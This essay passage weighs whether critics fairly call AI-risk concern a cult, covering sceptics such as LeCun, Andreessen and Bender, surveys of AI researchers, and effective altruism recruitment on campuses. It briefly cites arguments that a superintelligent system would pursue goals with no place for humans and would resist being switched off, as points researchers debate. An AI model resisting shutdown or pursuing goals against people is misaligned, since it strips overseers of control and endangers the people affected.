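- Large companies can use it to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-source models.
- Entrepreneurs can use it to impress investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
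- It attracts attention cheaply.
- It allows executives and legislators to "play savior".
- New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply with them.

Ng added that some people begin with mild warnings, receive praise for them and become more alarmist. They then keep going because they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

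This is a debunking argument, though Ng does not mention cults or religion. It is incomplete, because the same bias could affect Ng, who had joked about Mars in front of audiences and would find it awkward to change his mind. Sceptics also have incentives. Ng's company teaches people to build AI, so he has reason to care if fear keeps students away, although he may well have cared anyway.

Ng then told readers not to rely too heavily on such explanations. He wrote that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about whether a particular policy would do good or harm. He also described himself as "strongly pro open source". California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and another article in that issue of The Batch called the veto a narrow escape.

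### Kyunghyun Cho on hero scientists

In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat interviewed Kyunghyun Cho of New York University about it. Cho did early work on machine translation that helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT. He knows the people he was criticising, since Bengio once supervised him.

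In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*, Cho objected first that the subject was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the whole transcript of a recent Senate hearing on AI and found no proposal for addressing the technology's immediate harms or using its immediate benefits. When a senator raised military uses of AI, Sam Altman did not suggest how to regulate them.

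Cho then criticised the attention that journalists gave to Hinton and Bengio. He said that no scientist has ever emerged from twenty years in a laboratory with a thinking machine, because thousands of people contribute to every advance. The organisers of open letters put the same two famous names at the top, and Cho thought that this "hero worship" was harming science. He also disliked effective altruism, and said that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex" and wanted to rescue everyone from a doom that only they could see.

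Hughes would have called this last trait messianism, so Cho came close to the religious comparison, but Cho did not call anyone a cultist. He said he had "immense respect" for Hinton and Bengio, and that people are free to disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, because neither question belongs to the hard sciences. He declined to give his own estimate because he was just one individual and his authority was "not well-calibrated".

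Cho is right that a famous name should not settle the matter. But that is a reason to examine Hinton's argument, and it applies equally to famous sceptics. VentureBeat's interviewer also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the statement, got over 90 per cent of its money from a foundation funded by two prominent effective altruists. That could explain why the statement existed and why so many people heard about it, but not why Hinton and Bengio agreed with it.

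### LeCun and Chollet say "cult"

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who thinks the fear of extinction is foolish. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, he called the fear "preposterous" at a Meta event in Paris, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. By that September he had gone further and compared such fears to an "apocalyptic cult", according to the introduction to TIME's interview with him, *Yann LeCun*.

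LeCun made the charge most fully in posts that followed a leak of messages from a chat group belonging to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. One member described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping and eating. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports his view that "apocalyptic cults" were making people feel helpless. He accepted that a frightening risk can be real, and that fear can spur people to look for solutions, but wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". He also complained that a small number of radicals with rich, terrified donors had gained great influence over policymakers.

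These two complaints describe different people. Those who lobby a legislature plainly think the disaster is avoidable and haven't given up, so LeCun's account of despair doesn't apply to them. A critic of the group selected the messages, so they are weak evidence even about its ordinary members, although he said that not everyone in it was affected in the same way. In one message, a member reminded the others that "experts are wrong all the time", which a high-control group would try to stop its members from saying.

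François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote that he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within ten or twenty years, and from others who had stopped because they expected AI to bring an age of abundance by then. According to The Decoder's paraphrase, he concluded that "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" were similar eschatological cults.

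Chollet's version of the comparison is better than LeCun's because it covers people who are hopeful about AI as well as those who fear it. The hopeful are closer to Cohn's millenarians, and someone who spends their pension because of a predicted date has made the kind of costly commitment that Festinger studied. But Chollet describes only the people who happened to write to him. He does not show that a leader or a group told them to stop saving, which the ordinary sense of "cult" would require.

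#### LeCun's other arguments

LeCun has offered arguments as well as the word "cult". He told TIME that engineers would not build a superintelligence and switch it on untested, just as nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people in an untried jet and sent it across the Atlantic. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. He thinks designers could likewise build AI systems that can't produce output that breaks certain rules, and that writing those rules would be somewhat like writing laws.

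TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died while engineers were learning to make aircraft safe. The comparison with AI is weak here because people could study each crash and build a better plane, whereas Yudkowsky fears a first AI failure that leaves nobody to learn from it.

LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, whereas orangutans are clever but largely solitary and have no wish to dominate. This is a good answer to the claim that clever beings naturally crave power, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A mining company, for example, may flatten a hill without wanting to dominate the animals that live there.

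LeCun acknowledged to TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". Meta was giving away its models at the time, and strict rules on open models would have hurt it.

By May 2026 he was also disputing forecasts by AI executives that their products would soon cause mass unemployment. Unlike forecasts of extinction by AI, these could be compared with existing statistics. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had fallen from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 6.4 per cent in March 2026.

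### Two routes into the field

Two groups that agree on little else brought religious language about AI risk into machine learning. The first is scholars who study AI's effects on society. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had written a well-known 2021 paper with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They replied within days that the letter's hypothetical risks were "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which ignored actual harms such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies.

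Bender's deeper objection is that a language model produces plausible strings of words without understanding them, and that readers supply the meaning. On this view, boosters who hope for a machine god and doomers who fear one make the same mistake about what the technology does. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the point in their book *The AI Con* (2025).

People in this first group vary in how much they use religious words, and "ideology" is not itself a religious word. Gebru has used religious words freely. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies, has objected without them, telling ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) excerpts the ABC News article. An essay in Schneier on Security's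 *AI Risks* (2023) falls in between. It calls effective altruism a radical movement and warns that a "dogmatic" longtermist would sacrifice people today to prevent a "prophesied" extinction.

Investors and advocates of open-source AI formed the second group. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI companies, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between Baptists, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining society, and bootleggers, who wanted the ban because they would profit from it. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

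Andreessen offered three explanations for the Baptists. He said that some scientists exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem important, that others are paid to worry, and that AI risk "has developed into a cult" with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". In support, he defined millenarianism as the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming. He accepted that the cult's members were sincere, but said that their beliefs were extreme and should not determine laws.

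That definition fits Andreessen almost as well as it fits the people he criticised. He expects AI to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a brilliant assistant, end a long period of slow economic growth, and, in the words of his title, save the world. He also gave no evidence that people who worry about AI live under a group's control.

The essay makes a better argument that does not depend on the cult comparison. He asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI hold, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was close. Those are fair questions, and safety researchers have answered them only in part.

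LeCun's complaints in 2023 resembled Andreessen's more than Bender's. Muffett's *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reproduces in full a post in which LeCun set out "The Doomer's Delusion" step by step. According to LeCun, doomers believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and infer that a few companies must control it under tight regulation. They then want remote kill switches, permanent liability for anyone who builds a model, and a ban on open-source AI. To get all this, they frighten the public with "prophecies of doom", using money from "well-intentioned but clueless billionaires".

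The timing is consistent with LeCun picking up the word "cult" from people like Andreessen. LeCun was using the word "preposterous" about a week after Andreessen's essay appeared, and TIME quoted him using the phrase "apocalyptic cult" three months later. But Cegłowski had compared believers in superintelligence to a cult in 2016, and LeCun could easily have thought of the comparison himself.

#### Why opponents share the frame

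Bender wants governments to restrain AI companies and Andreessen wants governments to leave them alone, so it is odd that both describe AI safety advocates in such similar terms.

One reason machine learning academics took up the comparison is that critics in the field also have to explain how Hinton and Bengio, who know as much about neural networks as anyone alive, could be badly wrong. Answering each of their arguments takes a long time, and the audience may not follow. Attributing the worry to an ideology or a cult explains all the worried experts at once.

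The two camps also compete with safety advocates for politicians' limited attention. If a senator spends the morning on extinction risk, Gebru loses a chance to discuss discrimination, and Andreessen may face a licensing law that he thinks will severely harm small companies. They can both object to the senator's focus without agreeing on what the senator should do instead.

But these critics disagree about who belongs to the religion. Gebru includes enthusiasts who promise a utopia, and therefore Andreessen. Andreessen counts only the people who want to slow AI down. Chollet's two cults would probably leave out anyone who makes modest claims for the technology. If they had all noticed the same feature of the same group, they should roughly agree about who is in it. Their shared use of religious language, despite their opposite politics, is therefore weaker evidence that the comparison is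 accurate than it seems.

### How common the charge is

| Critic | What they said about the worried | Is it religious language? |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | They have incentives to spread fear and can "play savior". | No |
| Cho | "Hero worship" and a "savior complex" distort the debate. | Only loosely |
| Bender | They follow a "dangerous ideology". | No |
| Myers West | They offer rhetoric more than analysis. | No |
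| LeCun | They resemble "apocalyptic cults". | Yes |
| Chollet | They form an eschatological cult, as singularitarians do. | Yes |
| Gebru | They belong to a "secular religion". | Yes |
| Andreessen | They are a "millenarian apocalypse cult". | Yes |

This list cannot show how common the charge is, because journalists like to quote insults. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides better evidence by examining what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists, executives and critics talk for two or three hours. The paper was released in December 2025, and its expanded version of September 2026 covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

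They used three language models. Two independently summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. The third compared the results and produced a final version. Each premise was assigned to one of five types: facts about the present, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

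Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person. They looked for the premise at which each of the 9,182 pairs first diverged. Causal premises made up 40.1 per cent of these points of divergence, but 28.6 per cent of all premises. Forecasts made up 25.7 per cent of the divergences and 10.7 per cent of premises. Premises about values and current facts made up a smaller share of the divergences than of all premises. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible, but disagreed about whether designers can foresee and control what an advanced system does.

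The researchers also catalogued the causal arguments on each side. The table shows some of those about existential risk.

| Argument | Side | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. | Worried | 14 | 12 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. | Not worried | 10 | 10 |
| People neglect the danger out of complacency or denial. | Worried | 6 | 6 |
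| Other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, deserve more concern. | Not worried | 5 | 5 |
| Fear of doom causes harmful restrictions and crowds out real problems. | Not worried | 4 | 4 |
| A century of robot fiction has taught people to be afraid. | Not worried | 2 | 2 |
| Prominent men fear losing status to a cleverer machine. | Not worried | 1 | 1 |
| Talk of doom is an error resembling religious belief. | Not worried | 1 | 1 |

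Only one speaker, whom the catalogue does not name, made the religious argument. This speaker claimed that believers, when asked how AI would kill everyone, make up a mechanism without evidence, as the founders of a religion might.

Psychological explanations were more common among the worried. Six of them said that sceptics were complacent or in denial. This is also a debunking argument, and it has the same weakness as the charge of religion, because a person can be in denial about a danger that turns out not to exist.

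The podcast probably understates how often people use the word "cult". Guests are usually polite in a long conversation, and the method looks for reasoning, so a passing insult would not count. The guests are also prominent people chosen by one host. But if the comparison were central to the case against AI risk, more than one of them should have relied on it when they had hours to explain themselves. Truong and colleagues work through an example that sets LeCun's arguments beside those that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, made in another episode. Neither man's reasoning there involves the cult comparison. LeCun argues that progress will be gradual, that good AI systems can defend against bad ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Against the first point, Yampolskiy argues that systems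 will keep improving, modifying themselves and interacting with malevolent people. Against the other two, he argues that an existential risk allows no second chance.

Yampolskiy also wrote, with Ambartsoumean, the 2023 survey of AI risk scepticism that quotes Russell on Mars. They sort sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the arguments are mistaken. Their first categories are that the danger is too distant, that people understand too little to prepare for it, and that other problems matter more. These are claims about AI and about priorities, and Ng and Cho have made all three between them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise in their introduction to reveal critics' motivations, but later say they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive, and Ng came to much the same conclusion about people who warn of AI risk.

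"Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk", a 2025 paper by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructs three arguments that sceptics often make in the press. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The second is that the danger comes from human weakness and misuse rather than from AI itself. The third is that people would have several opportunities to intervene before an AI system could destroy humanity. Cho and Gebru make the first argument, and LeCun's comparison with jets is a version of the third. None of the three depends on whether belief in the risk is religious, so sceptics can drop the cult comparison and still make all of them.

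### What researchers believe

In his post calling the doomers deluded, LeCun also said the prominent scientists who agreed with them were "an infinitesimal minority in the AI community". Cho agreed with a colleague who had called people worried about AI a fringe group, even within machine learning. Surveys of researchers can test such claims.

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest such survey. It contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. They put a 50 per cent chance on machines being able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, if science continues without disruption. That is much sooner than Ng's "hundreds of years". AI Impacts also asked about extinction, giving three versions of the question to different people.

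| What the question asked for the probability of | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing that outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

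The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of those who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Whether LeCun was right depends on which belief he meant. Few researchers share Yudkowsky's view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and the typical respondent thought extinction or disempowerment unlikely. But a large share put the chance at one in ten or higher, a risk most people would find alarming in an aircraft or a medicine. A sceptic can justifiably call Yudkowsky's view fringe, but would be mistaken to apply that label to everyone who takes the danger seriously.

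The second question describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. It should have received a lower estimate, but its median was twice as high. Evidently many respondents had no settled number in mind and reacted to the wording. The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so someone who answered 5 per cent might have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

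Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The organisers tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and revealing little about the survey's content beforehand. By the survey's lowest figure, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. In the extreme case where every researcher who did not reply would have put it lower, that share would fall to about 6 per cent of everyone contacted (38 per cent of 15 per cent). The answers date from 2023, and AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026.

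Severin Field's survey, "Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?", appeared in February 2025. It was much smaller, with 111 AI experts, but Field asked about their knowledge as well as their fears. He found that 78 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The statement is easy to accept, since a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and concern requires no particular action. His respondents tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't.

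Only 21 per cent of the 111 people in Field's sample had heard of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both used to argue that AI is dangerous. Since 78 per cent agreed with the statement about catastrophic risks, at least 57 per cent must have agreed without knowing the term, assuming that everyone answered both questions. Those people are unlikely to have got their concern from the rationalists' essays, where the idea appears constantly. The cult explanation therefore seems to fail for most of the sample, though it might still hold for some of those who knew the term.

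Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts, and he took this as a reason to explain the basic ideas more clearly. Learning the arguments may persuade people, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. A critic could add that members of any movement know its vocabulary better than outsiders do. A one-off survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to survey sceptical experts before and after teaching them the arguments.

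## Recruiting students and researchers to AI safety

Effective altruists have spent heavily on field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on a problem. Critics who compare AI safety to a religion could use this in a debunking argument, claiming that people believe in AI risk because of field-building rather than evidence.

In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Washington Post, 2023), Nitasha Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a foundation that gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. It made AI a priority in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who helped run it, wrote that people had little status or money to gain from working on AI's risks. The foundation therefore set out to train young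 people who would join leading companies and push for change from inside.

In the eighteen months before Tiku's report, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Open Philanthropy paid many of the students who led them.

### From reading group to job

A student who goes the whole way usually passes through five stages, though people skip some of them and many leave early.

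1. The student joins an introductory reading group, which organisers often call a fellowship although it is unpaid. Another student leads weekly discussions of set texts.
2. An organiser invites the student to a one-to-one conversation about their interests and career.
3. The student goes to a retreat or conference, often at no cost. The Global Challenges Project, for example, ran three-day workshops on existential risk and paid students' expenses.
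4. The student wins a paid fellowship. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for their group's expenses. Other fellowships pay newcomers to do research under a mentor.
5. The student takes a job at an AI company or a safety charity, or stays on to recruit the next students.

Gabriel Mukobi cared mainly about farm animals when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, and he found the idea hard to believe. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, and he would "funnel" the most promising of them up through the trunk.

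In an email to students that September, he wrote that success with AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, and that failure could bring extinction. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. About 100 students had completed the group's discussions by the following summer, and the seminar counted towards their degrees.

Mukobi also wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This sounds more like a sect than anything else in Tiku's report, because professors are the people on a campus best able to find mistakes in the group's arguments. The reason Mukobi gave was more ordinary. Some people considered the field disreputable, and he wanted to protect the group's reputation. Even so, a student who learns a subject from other students and never hears an expert object has a weak basis for a career decision.

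Open Philanthropy funded a Stanford teacher who doubted that AI would end humanity, which a sect would be unlikely to do. It gave more than $1.5 million to Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, who taught a freshman class on human extinction, to start a research initiative on existential risk. Luby found the arguments about AI persuasive and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, did not expect AI to take over the computers it would need to end humanity, because he thought too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years.

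Edwards complained that the movement's online forums had become a substitute for peer review. Writers revised their posts in response to comments, and he liked how readable the results were, but no outside expert had checked them. He called this "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. By then, a new postdoctoral fellow was due to teach a class on alignment in Stanford's computer science department, which Edwards said would be "a regular Stanford class".

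The AI safety clubs have since become more separate from effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Uni Groups Team*, a list of staff posts, shows that in April 2024 the centre was looking for someone to help found a separate organisation to support AI safety groups. Effective altruism clubs still exist, and 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived one at the University of Pennsylvania, where students ate pizza and talked about their careers.

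### What insiders complained about

In *Bad omens in current community building*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hawking (2022) warned that student groups were driving away the people effective altruism needed most. Hawking had read many of Yudkowsky's essays before university but still disliked the local group immediately. It invited new students to book a walk with a committee member, who would tell them about effective altruism and give them career advice, and Hawking felt this was too much like a student religious group.

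A friend of Hawking's at another university joined the introductory course. In the first session the organisers asked for criticism, and he gave some. They thanked him, gave no satisfying reply, and then built on the claims he had disputed. Hawking also found that some organisers read their introductions from a script, and that others kept notes on private conversations in a customer database without asking. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

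Hawking blamed the focus on increasing the number of "highly engaged" effective altruists. The movement's leaders wanted more of these people, who are easy to count, but under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hawking imagined two new students to show how this might happen. Alice has met plenty of people with grand theories, so she disputes the assumptions and waits to be convinced. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do with his life. An organiser who is counting recruits will focus on Bob. Alice leaves, and within a few years people like Bob are running the group and choosing the next recruits.

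If Hawking is right, a group could become nearly unanimous about AI without changing many people's minds, because the doubters left. Its near-unanimity would then give outsiders little reason to accept its views. In a way, this criticism is more damaging than the charge of brainwashing, because it doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions or unusual power over others.

James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, agreed that effective altruism can seem cult-like because of its heavy outreach and how seriously members take its ideas. He recalled being fervent and unconvincing himself when he was new. But he doubted that many groups were trying to raise the number. Most organisers he knew had a few hours a week between classes, and their groups were too chaotic to optimise for anything. He said they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. His explanation is more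 charitable to organisers than Hawking's and is probably true of many groups, but Alice would leave whichever explanation was right.

Hawking's evidence came from a handful of friends and conversations. One friend called effective altruism a cult although, as far as Hawking knew, he had never been to an event. People evidently pick up the label secondhand. An organiser in Cambridge reported overhearing about ten groups of three students call effective altruism a cult after passing its stall at a freshers' fair. They were perhaps one or two per cent of the people who came by. Others said the free books felt like doctrine, and one person compared them to free Bibles. A group in Boston lends its books instead, which is cheaper and looks less like missionary work.

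#### A convert at Columbia

Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism club and explained why in *University EA groups need fixing* (2023). He had heard as a freshman that the club was a cult, and joined because he was intrigued. Three months later the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference. At the retreat people kept mentioning ideas he had never heard of, and he would nod and say "that makes sense." He knew he shouldn't change his mind after each conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it.

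He wrote that it took him several months to "sober up". By then he had noticed that people at events approved when he said he cared about AI safety, and that nobody asked him why. When he began to have doubts, they expected him to defend his doubts.

His description of the eight-week introductory fellowship is a parody, as he admits, but it shows the order of the topics. The first three weeks covered doing good with money and time, comparing charities, and empathy for animals. The next three covered the end of the world, future generations and AI. In the seventh week, the facilitator asked what students thought, and then lectured anyone who disagreed. In the eighth, students were sent to conferences and retreats. Students who liked the first three weeks but not the next three might decide the club wasn't for them, so the ones who stayed were mostly worried about extinction.

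Banerjee taught the course himself. In its last week, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, although neither of the last two had any background in AI. He spent his time pushing those two towards conferences and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have asked the two who chose AI safety how they had reached that view.

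His account of his conversion supports a debunking argument quite well. The people at the retreat would have told him the same things whether or not they were right, and he had no time to check. He says he believed them because they were confident and there were many of them. They may still have had better reasons themselves, and he grants that AI safety may really be the most important problem of our time.

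But his evidence suggests that the methods are not very powerful. Three of his five students heard the full course and chose something else. He later ran a retreat for new members from four universities, failed to convince any of them to take effective altruism seriously, and felt like a failure. He suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence people, since those who become most involved often had similar views already. That would help explain why retreats seem to work, because students who agree to spend a weekend on existential risk are likely to be more receptive to the subject than other students.

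William MacAskill replied sympathetically that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that he would think differently if he had spent his time with different people. He added that senior researchers were more uncertain than the general mood suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre close to the movement, were rather sceptical that AI would cause extinction. He thought AI safety should have its own movement so that it did not take over effective altruism.

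Another reply came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Its workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. The staff knew this was risky, so they taught reasoning methods and avoided conclusions about AI, although many of them were convinced that AI was dangerous. This person was dismayed to learn that student retreats were using such an atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

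In May 2024 Jessica McCurdy of the Centre for Effective Altruism published advice for organisers, *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*. She warned them against being too zealous or too exclusionary, because either could turn away talented people and damage a group's thinking. She also warned against being too open. The advice shows that the centre took the complaints seriously, though organisers may not have followed it.

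### A public message and a core one

Banerjee's fellowship began with charity and reached AI in week six. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that the whole movement worked this way from the start. She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, collecting more than 12,000 texts and analysing 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three community forums. She did not interview members because she expected them to be more candid with each other than with her.

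She found that the movement had a public version, aimed at newcomers, about donating to the global poor, and a core version about AI, existential risk and the far future. Both versions used the same phrases.

| Phrase | What newcomers understand | What committed members mean |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live. | People matter equally whenever they live, including the unborn. |
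| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming pills may improve schooling more than books do. | Reducing extinction risk may do more good than fighting poverty. |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates of expected value that start from subjective guesses |
| The most effective charities | Those that GiveWell recommends, such as malaria charities | AI safety organisations, and effective altruists' own careers |

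The Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, a term from marketing. The funnel starts with a large audience that has heard of the movement and narrows through followers, participants and contributors to a core whose members usually devote their careers to the cause. In Gleiberman's account, the shared phrases are a "credibility bridge" in which each step seems to follow from the last, so someone who starts by agreeing that it is good to help others can end up helping to prepare humanity to colonise the galaxy.

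Her best evidence is what leading members said to each other. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, told a high-school student that a new careers group was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that the public face of effective altruism could only be sending money to Africa, because people instantly recognise that as good. Scott Alexander thought supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

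Jan Kulveit, who runs summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers, was happy with the focus on the far future but uneasy about how he had found out about it. He said the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church", in which newcomers hear easy ideas and learn very different ones as they become more involved. Ozy Brennan, who later criticised the TESCREAL idea, urged members to say which cause they thought best. Guides now advise organisers to mention AI early so that nobody feels tricked.

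Some leaders chose to talk about poverty first and keep AI in the background, so a newcomer who felt misled had reason to. The practice resembles proselytising, but it also resembles ordinary politics, where a party that wants to reform the tax code may campaign on the price of bread.

Gleiberman goes further and says that people who move down the funnel are "being indoctrinated into a belief system", but her evidence doesn't show this. She quotes members who changed their minds after years of discussion, as people also do when they hear good arguments. One of these members wrote that he "never felt duped". The movement's principle can lead honest people to either cause, because someone who thinks we can't influence the far future will buy malaria nets, while someone who thinks we can may work on AI. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing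 good.

Everything she read was also public. Scientology keeps its advanced teachings from members who haven't completed the earlier courses, but a newcomer to effective altruism could read its core ideas on a forum immediately.

When Mukobi was recruiting later, he concealed different things. His email to Stanford students openly mentioned human extinction but left out effective altruism and longtermism. AI had become a respectable subject by then, while effective altruism was about to become an embarrassment when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November.

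### How the field decides what it knows

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the wider community that these students join. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as the TESCREAL paper. An epistemic culture is the set of habits a group of experts uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Particle physicists and molecular biologists, for example, have different ideas of what makes an experiment convincing.

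Ahmed and colleagues describe four activities that spread and develop the field's ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A forecast that dangerous AI may arrive soon gives a student a reason to change careers. The student then writes papers or enters a competition, and the growing body of work makes the subject look more established to future students and donors.

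The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* puts this more strongly. According to its hosts' summary, Ahmed thinks that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, and that much of the field is rooted in American fear of China. The point about China fits people who want the United States to build advanced AI first, but applies much less to PauseAI and others who want everyone to stop.

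This account explains how a few thousand people came to share a vocabulary and a sense of emergency within about a decade, but not whether the emergency is real. Cancer research, which addresses a real problem, also has forecasts, prizes, career advice and donors who read its papers. Ahmed and colleagues say they will not explore parallel communities in depth because they want to describe this one closely, so they can't show how far it differs from other young fields. That comparison would be worth making because an unusual share of AI safety's early money came from a few donors who already believed in the problem, which gives the field less reason to look for evidence that the problem is small.

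According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the special issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. Safety researchers would say something similar about the AI industry's influence on people who play down the danger.

### Persuading established researchers

Advocates have also approached people who already have careers, and who may be less likely than students to go along with their friends. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, mostly for between forty minutes and an hour. All but five were chosen because they had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

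Gates asked whether and when people would build AI with very general abilities, then presented each researcher with two arguments. The first was that a highly intelligent system will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, a version of instrumental convergence, was that such a system would resist being switched off. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates published an analysis of the answers in 2023.

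| Response | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Thought that people would eventually build very general AI | 75% |
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Might be interested in working on alignment | 13 of the 55 who answered |
| Said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 51% |
| Said then that it had led them to do something new at work | 15% |

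The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who disagreed often said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would catch mistakes by testing systems before release. Some pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Many who might have worked on alignment wanted a specific research question first.

These conversations had almost none of the features that worried Banerjee. Nobody flew the researchers to San Francisco or surrounded them with friendly believers, and they could end the call whenever they liked. About half still reported a lasting effect. The arguments can therefore make an impression, though usually a modest one, on experts who are under little social pressure.

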